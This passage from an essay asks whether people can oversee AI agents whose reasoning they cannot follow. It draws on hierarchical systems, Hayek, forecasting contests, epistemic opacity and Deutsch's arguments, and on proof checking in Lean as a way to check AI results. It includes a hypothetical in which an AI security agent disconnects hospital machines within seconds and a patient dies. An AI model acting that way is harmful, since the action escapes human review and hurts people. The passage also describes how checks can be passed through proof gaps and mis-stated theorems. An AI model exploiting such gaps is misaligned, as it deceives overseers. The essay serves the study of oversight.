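Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems to be common. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts each, and customers keep interrupting them. One assembles each watch as a single unit, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. The other builds stable units of about ten parts and then joins them, so he loses little work when interrupted. Simon calculated that with a 1% chance of interruption at each step, the first would take about 4,000 times as long as the second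 to finish a watch. On this account, complex things that last tend to consist of units that hold together by themselves.

This is a good answer to the tax example. The finance ministry can work without understanding housing policy if it has a definition of income and the housing ministry tells it the rate at which the benefit shrinks. The recent mathematics projects also support Simon's argument. Claude's agents failed at Fermat's Last Theorem until they had a map of which theorems depended on which, and Axiom's system split its proof into hundreds of tasks. AI agents with far more throughput than people still needed to divide the work, and human reviewers can use those divisions. Overseers can also require such divisions, for example by refusing any policy package that does not state how each rule affects a household's next 100 of earnings.

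How well dividing up the review works depends on whether each part can be summarized briefly and whether anyone knows what the summary should contain. In the odd-number case, a short summary is enough because each group of reviewers need only report whether its own count is odd. But reviewers who don't know the rule could report many other things and leave that out. Simon acknowledged that if important systems are complex but lack this layered structure, they may largely escape human observation and understanding. Nobody has shown whether AI agents generally produce complex plans without this structure, but an agent that can consider all the parts together has less need than a person to keep them separate.

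### Markets, ministries and summaries

*AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, builds on Simon's work to make a broader reply. Modern societies already run on systems that process more information than any person can grasp, including markets, bureaucracies and democracy. These systems use "coarse-grainings", simplified pictures that leave out most of the detail, such as prices, census categories and the inflation rate. On this view, AI is a new technology of the same general sort and will have its own blind spots.

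Officials in these systems also coordinate without direction from the top, by constantly adjusting to one another. The essay cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1965 that central coordination may be only the visible part of an iceberg. In the tax example, a housing official who hears complaints from families might call the finance ministry, and the two could fix the rules without anyone overseeing the whole.

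The essay also describes how AI could help large organisations, which are often unaware of what information they hold. Paperwork in a Nebraska field office might turn out to matter when somebody combines it with statistics from Florida and national data from Washington, and language models can bring such records together far more easily than people can. But these models do best on common patterns and worst on rare or new cases, and they may give no warning when a case is beyond their abilities. A summary of 10,000 public comments could easily leave out the one that describes a problem nobody had thought of.

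Its strongest point is that officials have to choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale, as the American War Production Board did when it weighed military needs against civilian ones. More computing power does not settle how much of one to give up for the other. Part of what looks like integration across domains is therefore a political choice, and an overseer can follow an AI agent's calculations and still disagree with its choice.

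All this shows that people can live with systems that no one fully grasps, but it is weaker evidence that they oversee them well. Before the financial crisis of 2008, supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time and paid too little attention to what would happen if many banks got into trouble together. The essay has an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where grain merchants introduced standard grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for the higher grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how, because the grading looked like a technical matter.

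### Hayek and the person on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made the classic case against putting all the facts in one place. He argued, against supporters of central planning, that the knowledge a board would need to run an economy efficiently is never available to a single mind. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which lorry is half empty today or which machine is standing idle.

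Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society* describes a planner who works from statistics, cannot take direct account of local circumstances, and so has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". But that person knows too little about the rest of the economy to decide well alone. Prices supply the missing information. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few of them know about the mine. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* repeats the example of the pencil, which Milton Friedman made famous. Thousands of people help to produce a pencil, but nobody knows how to make one from start to finish.

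Hayek's argument implies that an AI agent without the local facts is no better placed to decide than a planning board, however well it reasons, and that the person on the spot may be the only one able to see its mistakes. But if AI can collect those facts, that person loses the advantage.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is weakening Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data that a company can move and letting headquarters process much more of it at once. They point to Walmart, whose analysts can see from sales records what a shopkeeper once knew about customers. In the 1980s, managers at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies got instructions from an earlier system on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out samples.

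Their model makes the second effect precise. A company has N units, of which headquarters can process K. Let λ be the factor by which coordination raises the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Central control is then certain to be the more efficient arrangement if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten units and an α of one half, coordination has to make effort about 8.1 times as valuable for this condition to hold if headquarters can process only two units. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, a factor of just over 1.6 is enough.

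Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will remain hard to collect, that people are better at some rare cases, and that laws may keep decisions local. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could instead decentralize decisions. In a franchise, much of the hard-to-explain knowledge about marketing and supply chains is held at headquarters, while the local routines are already in a manual. AI could give a café owner the knowledge held at headquarters, and the owner might then do without headquarters.

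Neither side has much evidence yet from the kind of AI they have in mind, and the model concerns who should own assets within a firm, which is a very different question from how to run a country. Both outcomes still carry a risk for an overseer. Under central control, the local managers who might have caught an error are following instructions and may stop learning what they would need to know to catch it. If AI spreads decisions among thousands of independent owners, the trouble may arise from how their choices interact, and no one is responsible for reviewing those interactions.

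### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting is a reasonable test of whether AI systems are better than people at combining fields. A question about an election or an oil price can draw on politics, economics and technology, and the answer eventually becomes known. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

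The points are easier to judge as probabilities. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A deficit of 0.26 points is equivalent to the bots saying 50% when the professionals say 50.13%. In the second quarter of 2025 the deficit was 20.03 points, equivalent to the professionals saying 61% against the bots' 50%. By spring 2026 it had fallen to 1.25 points. The best individuals are still human, since four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer. But professionals held six of the top ten places that summer, down from nine in the spring.

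Other results are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models had probably tied with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they could not compete. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and AI.

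Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the July finding. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and its claim that Metaculus's professionals win by a large margin no longer fits the 2026 results. Its better objection is that an AI system that relies on market data will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the news behind the move means little. In a case involving the US central bank, the superforecasters barely changed their forecast, and they were right. If bots do rely on market prices, thousands of traders are doing some of the integration that the bots appear to do, which fits Hayek's account of prices.

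This evidence suggests that AI systems have caught up with the best people at combining fields, at least for short-term questions with clear answers, but have not clearly passed them. This undermines the claim that AI already integrates knowledge in ways no group of experts can match. The evidence is less reassuring about ordinary oversight, because the professionals in the spring contest had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. An official who must approve an agent's plan by the end of the afternoon is seldom a professional forecaster and may have nobody to ask.

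## Is the difference one of degree or of kind?

A team of professional forecasters with three days for each question can still match the best AI bots, while an official with one afternoon probably can't. The official's disadvantage is one of degree, because a few more days and good colleagues would remove most of it. Some writers expect AI to create a difference of kind, where no amount of time or help would let people follow what a system has worked out. It is hard to tell whether such a difference exists, partly because people fail to understand decisions for several unrelated reasons.

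### Three ways of not understanding

A decision is opaque when its reasons are hidden or nobody can yet read them, but a person could follow them if someone laid them out. Reasoning is too long to review when a reader could follow each step but doesn't have time to get through them all. A decision is incomprehensible when no person could follow its reasons, even with all of them laid out and unlimited time.

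A system can be opaque because its formula is a trade secret, whether or not the formula is hard to understand. When a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison in 2013, the judge consulted a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. Its maker kept the formula secret, so Loomis could not find out how it weighed the facts about him. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

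A 200-page court judgment has the opposite problem. The court publishes its reasons in full, but at 500 words a page, they take about seven hours to read at average speed. The losing side's lawyer will spend more than that reviewing them, but a citizen who wants to monitor the courts can't keep up, because even one judgment of this length a day would take up every working day.

It is harder to say whether a machine-written proof shows a difference of degree or of kind. Axiom's formal classification of the finite simple groups has about 43.1 million lines. A reader who spent ten seconds on each line, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 60 years to finish. The proof is too long to review but not incomprehensible, because the agents mostly followed arguments that mathematicians had already published.

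*Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) describes a case with less human guidance. Axiom's system proved an estimate in number theory from the bare statement, without human help, and wrote the proof in Lean. At first glance the proof looked nothing like the argument the mathematicians eventually published. They had to work through the code, reconstruct the ideas behind it and write them out for readers. They succeeded, so the proof was opaque but not incomprehensible, though someone who gave up on the first day might have thought it was. Being baffled at first is therefore poor evidence that people can't understand something.

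### Opaque to whom, and when

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave definitions of opacity that later writers often start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of that. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to reproduce.

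The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so opacity can end, for example when a company publishes its formula or a student learns the mathematics. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity also comes in degrees. Alvarado (2021) objects in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from the observer's limitations, so better training wouldn't help the observer.

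Humphreys's "essential" opacity covers both reasoning that is too long to go through and reasoning that is incomprehensible. He counts simulations as essentially opaque because nobody can go through the steps *in practice*, and he gives little weight to what people could do in principle. He points out that a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for prediction, whatever it could calculate in theory. An overseer with a deadline should probably share this attitude, but it overlooks the fact that long reasoning can sometimes be shortened.

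Suppose a clerk has to add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. At ten seconds for each addition, the job takes more than a year of working days. But 1 and 1,000,000 add up to 1,000,001, as do 2 and 999,999, and so on through 500,000 pairs. The total is therefore

500,000 × 1,000,001 = 500,000,500,000

which takes under a minute. Humphreys accepts that new mathematics could remove the opacity of a simulation in much the same way.

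Nobody has yet found such a shortcut for the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to 1,482 configurations, which a computer checked. A 1997 proof needed only 633 configurations. The new proof uses 8,202 and still relies on a computer, but it yields a faster method of colouring maps. Carsten Thomassen, one of the mathematicians behind it, would still like a proof that doesn't need a computer.

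The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the Appel–Haken proof had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. As *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) explains, he held that a traditional proof convinces people, can be written in a formal language and is surveyable, meaning that a person can read through and check it. The Appel–Haken proof met the first two conditions, but nobody could check all its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians had to trust the computer as a chemist trusts an instrument, so Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem partly by experiment.

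Other philosophers thought he had made too much of this. Paul Teller replied that a good mathematician's proof isn't a different sort of thing just because Teller can't follow it, and neither is a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow. He thought the new part was how people checked it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that calculation had always had an empirical side, even when done on paper. Appel recalled that at an early lecture on the proof, people over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer, while people under forty couldn't believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

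Secco and Pereira also distinguish *local* surveyability, the ability to check each step, from *global* surveyability, the ability to see why the steps are enough to establish the theorem. This distinction helps to place the proof among the three ways of not understanding. Appel and Haken could not check every step by hand, but they knew why checking that list of configurations would prove the theorem. Their proof was too long to review but still comprehensible. A proof would be incomprehensible if nobody could survey it globally, even after confirming every line.

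### Are some reasons beyond everyone?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI will make decisions of this kind. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. His example is a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant. If the bank reports all hundred facts and every weight in the network, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it reports only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 that also counted, and the decision might have been different without them.

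He supports this with an argument about compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model while keeping everything relevant, and some data can't be shortened without losing information. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so at least one can't be matched with a shorter string of its own. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten or more digits.

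The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to strings in general, most of which look random. A trained model works because the world contains regularities, which also make compression possible. An incompressible string can also be comprehensible, since anyone can read twenty random digits in full. The argument shows that short, fully accurate explanations can't always exist, but not how often important decisions lack one.

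People also don't usually need an explanation to be completely accurate. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that people always interpret a neural network at some chosen level of precision, which depends on what they want to do with the result. The loan applicant may only want to know whether a higher income would have changed the answer. A regulator looking for discrimination needs more detail, and an engineer who has to guarantee the system's behaviour needs more still.

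Yampolskiy's more direct argument is that understanding takes a certain level of ability, and that superintelligent systems will have ideas above everyone's level. He compares this to the simplified story adults give small children about where babies come from. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ of more than 250 would be beyond people, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other and don't measure how difficult an idea is. The child's limit is also temporary, since the child will grow up and understand the full account.

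*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) gives a more careful version. To understand a strategy, a person has to break it into a chain of steps, each simple enough for a human brain. If the strategy can't be broken down that way, people can check that it works but can never know why. The paper's example is move 37 in a 2016 game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a mistake but which later proved decisive. The argument is valid, but the example is weak, because professional players have since studied the game and can explain what the move achieved. The dispute is over whether there is any useful strategy that can't be broken down.

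### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could far exceed ours. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) summarises his general definition of superintelligence as any intellect significantly superior to humanity in all practical and relevant domains.

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can, but much faster.
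- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, roughly as people are better at it than other animals.

Speed alone would not make a system's thoughts impossible for people to understand. If a system thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, a reviewer would need about 27 years to retrace one day of its thinking, but could understand every step. A collective of human-level minds would also produce steps a person could understand, but a reviewer would have to check an enormous number of them and work out how they fit together. People have some experience with this problem from large companies.

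Only quality superintelligence would be a difference of kind. A chimpanzee couldn't understand quantum theory even with more time or more chimpanzees to help. But the other two forms, speed and collective superintelligence, might still lead to a difference of kind. Bostrom noted that each form could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so a fast mind of human quality could build one of higher quality.

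A single scale of intelligence doesn't settle whether the step up to such a mind is a difference in kind. To compare human-level and superhuman AI, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on the Legg–Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over every environment a computer could simulate. Two systems can have very different scores even if the weaker one could, given time, follow everything the stronger one does, and systems with similar scores can be unable to follow each other.

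### Deutsch's case for degree only

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, denies that quality superintelligence of this sort is possible. His position suggests a short argument:

1. Whatever can be explained can be computed.
2. A person with enough paper and time can follow any computation.
3. So nothing that can be explained is beyond people.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, limited only by speed and memory, "both of which can be equalized by technology". He rejects the idea that people might be to such systems as insects are to people.

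The first premise rests on the Church–Turing thesis. The original thesis is that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can compute anything a person could work out by following fixed rules with pen and paper. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends a physical version, under which no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Nobody can prove either version, but physicists know of no exception. On this view, an intelligent machine could solve problems in fewer steps than people need, but could not compute anything that people couldn't in principle compute themselves. The premise needs little defence for today's AI systems, since they run on ordinary computers.

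But the premise doesn't guarantee that everything computable has an explanation. An AI system might predict which prisoners will reoffend from thousands of weak correlations with no common cause, and there might be nothing more for people or the system to understand. Deutsch's conclusion would still hold, because it covers only what *can* be explained, but a prisoner who asked for the reason behind a decision would not get one.

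### The clerks

Following a computation can mean two things, and the second premise is much easier to defend under one of those meanings. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group turned them into instructions, and between 60 and 80 clerks did the sums. The English mathematician Charles Babbage reported that nine in ten of these clerks knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than the people who knew more.

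De Prony's clerks followed the calculation only in the sense that they carried it out, while the mathematicians knew why it gave the right tables. Testing the premise requires removing the mathematicians and giving the clerks a calculation that nobody designed step by step.

A language model is such a calculation. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token it produces. A clerk doing one every ten seconds, without stopping, would need about 63,000 years per token and more than eight million years for a hundred-word answer. A billion clerks sharing the work perfectly could finish the answer in about three days.

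Suppose the answer is that a city should deny housing benefit to a family. The clerks can read the answer, and each can confirm that their own sums were right, but none of them can tell why the sums led to refusal. Even if all billion clerks pooled their papers, they still couldn't tell, because they would only have the calculation they started with.

A person with paper and time can carry out any computation, but the argument requires people to understand it. The clerks don't, because they can check every step but can't grasp the computation as a whole. Some philosophers would answer that the system of clerks understands the decision. Perhaps it does, but the city can't question that system any more easily than it can question the model.

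### Defences and replies

Besides his argument from computation, Deutsch offers a reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The reply appears in *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length. Deutsch argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper always have. If no automation could overcome the obstacle, then Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which Deutsch thinks is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

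This argument infers too quickly that what is explicable to someone is explicable to us. An explanation that required a mind to relate fifty variables at once would involve nothing supernatural, but a person who could relate only four might never grasp it.

Deutsch's defenders can answer that people get past such limits by inventing concepts that turn many variables into one, which is how calculations that once needed an expert became school exercises. That record counts in their favour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes a similar conjecture about AI, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people could come to understand these systems with enough time and the right tools. But the historical record includes only explanations that people were able to grasp, so it would look the same if there were others that they could not.

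Other replies in the online discussion concern time and memory. A truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which neither people nor AI systems have, though AI systems' limits may be looser. An explanation too big for a brain to hold is just as unreachable as it would be if the difference were one of kind. A defender of Deutsch responds that people can create as much memory as they need, when they need it.

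However, extra memory helps only if the important results get back into someone's head. One participant in the discussion accepts that Einstein was cleverer with his pencil, but points out that he could reason further with what he had written down. A pencil user who couldn't do this would resemble the person in John Searle's "Chinese room", who follows instructions for answering questions in Chinese without knowing the language. The same participant imagines teaching a kindergartner the rules of Boolean logic (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not"). The child could manipulate the symbols correctly, but would have no idea what they were for and might not notice if they forgot one.

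The participant concedes that technology might one day enlarge a brain until it could understand anything, but adds that the enlarged person could not explain what they had understood to the original one. This second point is decisive for oversight. Deutsch may well be right that no explanation is permanently beyond people, but his argument gives no reason to think that a particular official, with the brain she has now, will understand a particular decision before she has to sign it.

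### When time, people or tools restore control

Overseers can decide what to do without settling the dispute about minds, by asking what it would take to regain control. For governance, a difference is one of degree if more time, more people or better tools would restore control, and one of kind if none of them would. Rost makes a related distinction between failures that better institutions could fix and failures that require new political theory. Rost traces the problem to the loss of a rough parity of "cognitive architecture" between those who govern and those they govern. The three tests of time, people and tools require no assumption about architecture, and they sometimes lead to a different answer.

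| Difficulty | Does more time help? | Do more people help? | Do better tools help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes, if the action can wait | No | Yes, against harms that someone foresaw |
| Volume | Yes, unless work arrives faster than reviewers finish it | Yes, if they have the expertise | Often |
| Integration | Somewhat | Only if someone examines the combination | Yes, if overseers know which interactions matter |
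| Incomprehensibility | No | No | Only by checking the result without the reasons |

Volume is usually a difference of degree, since a large enough team of qualified readers can get through even 15,000 pages of mathematics. Tools can also greatly reduce the amount of reading. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured ten proofs that OpenAI had released, about 20.6 megabytes of Lean in total. A person has to read only 0.263% of that to confirm that the proofs prove what they are supposed to. But the paper estimates that judging one of these short passages could take days, and it requires a specialist who is also fluent in Lean. A tool can therefore remove most of the reading and still leave a shortage of experts.

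A difference in integration can be one of degree or of kind. Ten more reviewers in each of the three ministries would still have missed the household that loses money by working more, but a computer model finds such households, so that difference is one of degree. The difference would be one of kind if the harm came from a combination that nobody knew to look for and no summary revealed.

Speed causes trouble even when the system is simple. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, which Fox cites among serious accidents with automated systems. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight servers, and obsolete code on that server began sending millions of orders. Before the market opened, staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error, but nobody acted on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission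 later explained the sequence in plain English.

Nothing about the failure was incomprehensible. The firm simply ran out of time, because control depends on the inequality

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

If a proper review takes two days and the harm is permanent after 45 minutes, the review would have to be 64 times as fast. That gap is purely quantitative, but adding reviewers wouldn't close it, and extra time doesn't help once the money is gone. A better tool would have helped at Knight, where an automatic limit on how much money the firm could commit would have stopped the orders. The commission faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls of this kind.

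A limit like that works because someone foresaw the danger. Suppose an AI agent defends a hospital's network and has seconds to respond to an attack. Waiting for approval would let the attacker in, and a larger security team would react no faster. The agent disconnects a group of machines, one of which controls the supply of a drug, and a patient dies. The next morning anyone can read the log and see what went wrong, but nobody had thought to write a rule about that machine. All three tests fail, so for governance the difference is one of kind, even though a competent technician could understand everything the agent did.

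Overseers can sometimes turn such a difference back into one of degree by changing the conditions the system works under. A bank that holds large transfers for a day gives its reviewers time, however fast the system that ordered them works. Backups and the power to undo an action extend the deadline further. But the bank gives up some of the speed it wanted from the system, and a competitor may decide to keep that speed.

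People do not necessarily lose control of an AI system when they cannot understand its reasoning. The proof checker Lean could confirm that a proof is correct even if no mathematician could understand it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that such a proof would be worth less to mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem is true, but grants that knowing only whether it is true can be useful. An engineer who needs the theorem to design a bridge might be satisfied with that.

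Few political decisions can be checked by a mechanical procedure. If an AI agent recommends a pension reform whose effects will take forty years to appear, and nobody can follow its reasons, enlarging the committee that reviews the proposal won't help. There will be no evidence of whether the reform worked until a generation has retired. The government could rely on the agent's record with earlier reforms, but only if it can judge that record without the agent's help.

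## Checking results without following the reasoning

An overseer who can't follow how an AI agent reached an answer may still be able to check it, because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. This is the main reason to think that overseers don't have to match the systems they oversee.

### Finding and checking

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. The simplest method is to divide by each prime in turn, which takes 24 divisions to find the answer, 89 and 97. Anyone given the answer can check it by multiplying the two numbers. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 100-digit factors by hand takes about 10,000 small multiplications, but finding them by trying every prime could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods exist, but no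 published method for ordinary computers is nearly as fast as multiplication.

The person checking doesn't need to trust the other person or know how they found 89, because a correct answer passes the test even if it was a guess.

A claim that no solution exists is harder to check than a proposed solution. If an AI agent draws up a hospital rota that must satisfy 200 staffing rules, a manager can check it against each rule. If the agent reports that no such rota exists, the manager has no rota to check, and a proof might be enormously long. An overseer has the same problem when an agent reports that no cheaper design is safe.

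Computer scientists call the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and the class where it can quickly check a proposed solution NP. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open. Oversight doesn't depend on the outcome. If the two classes turned out to be the same, finding solutions would become easier, and checking them would not become harder. Computers could also quickly check claims that a problem has no solution.

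### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a more specific belief about hard problems, turned out to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. Fifty choices allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, but anyone can check a single combination by going through the list once. The hypothesis held that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n choices, where c is some fixed number above zero.

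An OpenAI model refuted this with a method whose number of steps grows roughly as

2^(k × n × log log n / √(log n))

where k is a constant. As n grows, the factor that multiplies it shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that many proofs that other problems are hard have lost their support, because they assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it. The problems may still be hard. He adds that the new method brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and is far too slow to speed up every problem in NP.

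It also makes no difference in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method still amounts to trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ choices and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

Still, experts had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years, which is a reason to be wary of any safeguard that works only if a problem is too hard for AI to solve. A safeguard that relies on answers being easy to check is more reliable. The refutation also became easier to understand after its release. Fortnow mentions two simpler versions that other researchers posted within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later.

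### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians have long had to trust one another's results because nobody can personally verify everything they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a "trust bottleneck" that the proof-checking language Lean helps to remove. When a theorem is checked in Lean, a program checks the proof and a person reads the statement.

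The statement to be proved comes first, and it is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It covers all "natural numbers" a, b and c, but in Lean these include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

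Next, a person or an AI system writes the proof as a chain of small steps. To prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, for example, one writes them as 2j and 2k, and then shows that

2j + 2k = 2(j + k)

Each step has to follow from a rule of logic or from something already proved, so the author can't skip a step because it seems obvious.

A small program called the kernel then checks every step. The check is the same whether the proof came from a famous mathematician or an AI system that cheats. People have to trust the kernel, which is why its size matters. Users can also export a proof and check it independently, as de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean*. This is a useful precaution because Lean has had at least one "soundness bug" (Xena), a fault that could let a false result through.

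A person has to read the statement and all the definitions it uses, and make sure that the proof contains no shortcuts. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, from noze, describes two such shortcuts. The word "sorry" marks a gap that the author has promised to fill, and everything built on that gap still passes the check. Another command has part of the proof checked by a program much larger than the kernel. Software can search for both shortcuts, but comparing the formal statement with the intended one means judging a translation. Google DeepMind warns users of its *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of AI-written formalisations, that this comparison still needs a human.

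How much a person has to read to check a formal statement depends on the theorem. Within a day of the announcement, Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement about 3-SAT was the intended one, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Axiom's statement of the classification of the finite simple groups is much harder to check. Xena counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind it. At ten seconds a line, a person could read them in under 16 hours, whereas all the code that the statement imports, more than 250,000 lines, would take about 700 hours. But Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. By far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a slip in one of those definitions would probably have made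 the theorem false and so impossible to prove. A successful proof doesn't protect against a slip that makes a theorem too easy.

Even running the checker can be difficult for an outsider. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A regulator would need its own machine to repeat such checks independently.

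### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A model that makes progress on one problem in eleven is very useful if people can tell which attempts succeeded, but of little use otherwise.

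About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one of the three contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, mostly to repair proofs or to correct and clarify statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread and expected people to find others.

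The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean code keeps errors out. All three manuscripts failed because of a single mistake, and more than half of the 722 had no code, so a mistake placed at random would more likely than not have landed in one of those. The way the kernel works is a better reason for confidence, because it would have rejected a plus where the argument needed a minus.

That confidence covers only what the code states. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

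### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A statement can also match its author's words exactly and still not describe what anyone wanted. Suppose a council asks an AI agent for the bus timetable with the shortest average wait. Ninety passengers use the town stop and ten use the village stop. Under one timetable, people in town wait 10 minutes and villagers wait 30, for an average of 12. Under the other, everyone waits 16.

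If the formal statement averages over stops, the second timetable wins, by 16 minutes to 20. If it averages over passengers, the first wins, because

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12

The agent could give a valid proof that the second timetable is best, and a proof checker would accept it, even though the average passenger would wait four minutes longer than necessary. A mathematician couldn't say which average the council should use either, because the villagers have a reasonable case for the one that treats both stops equally.

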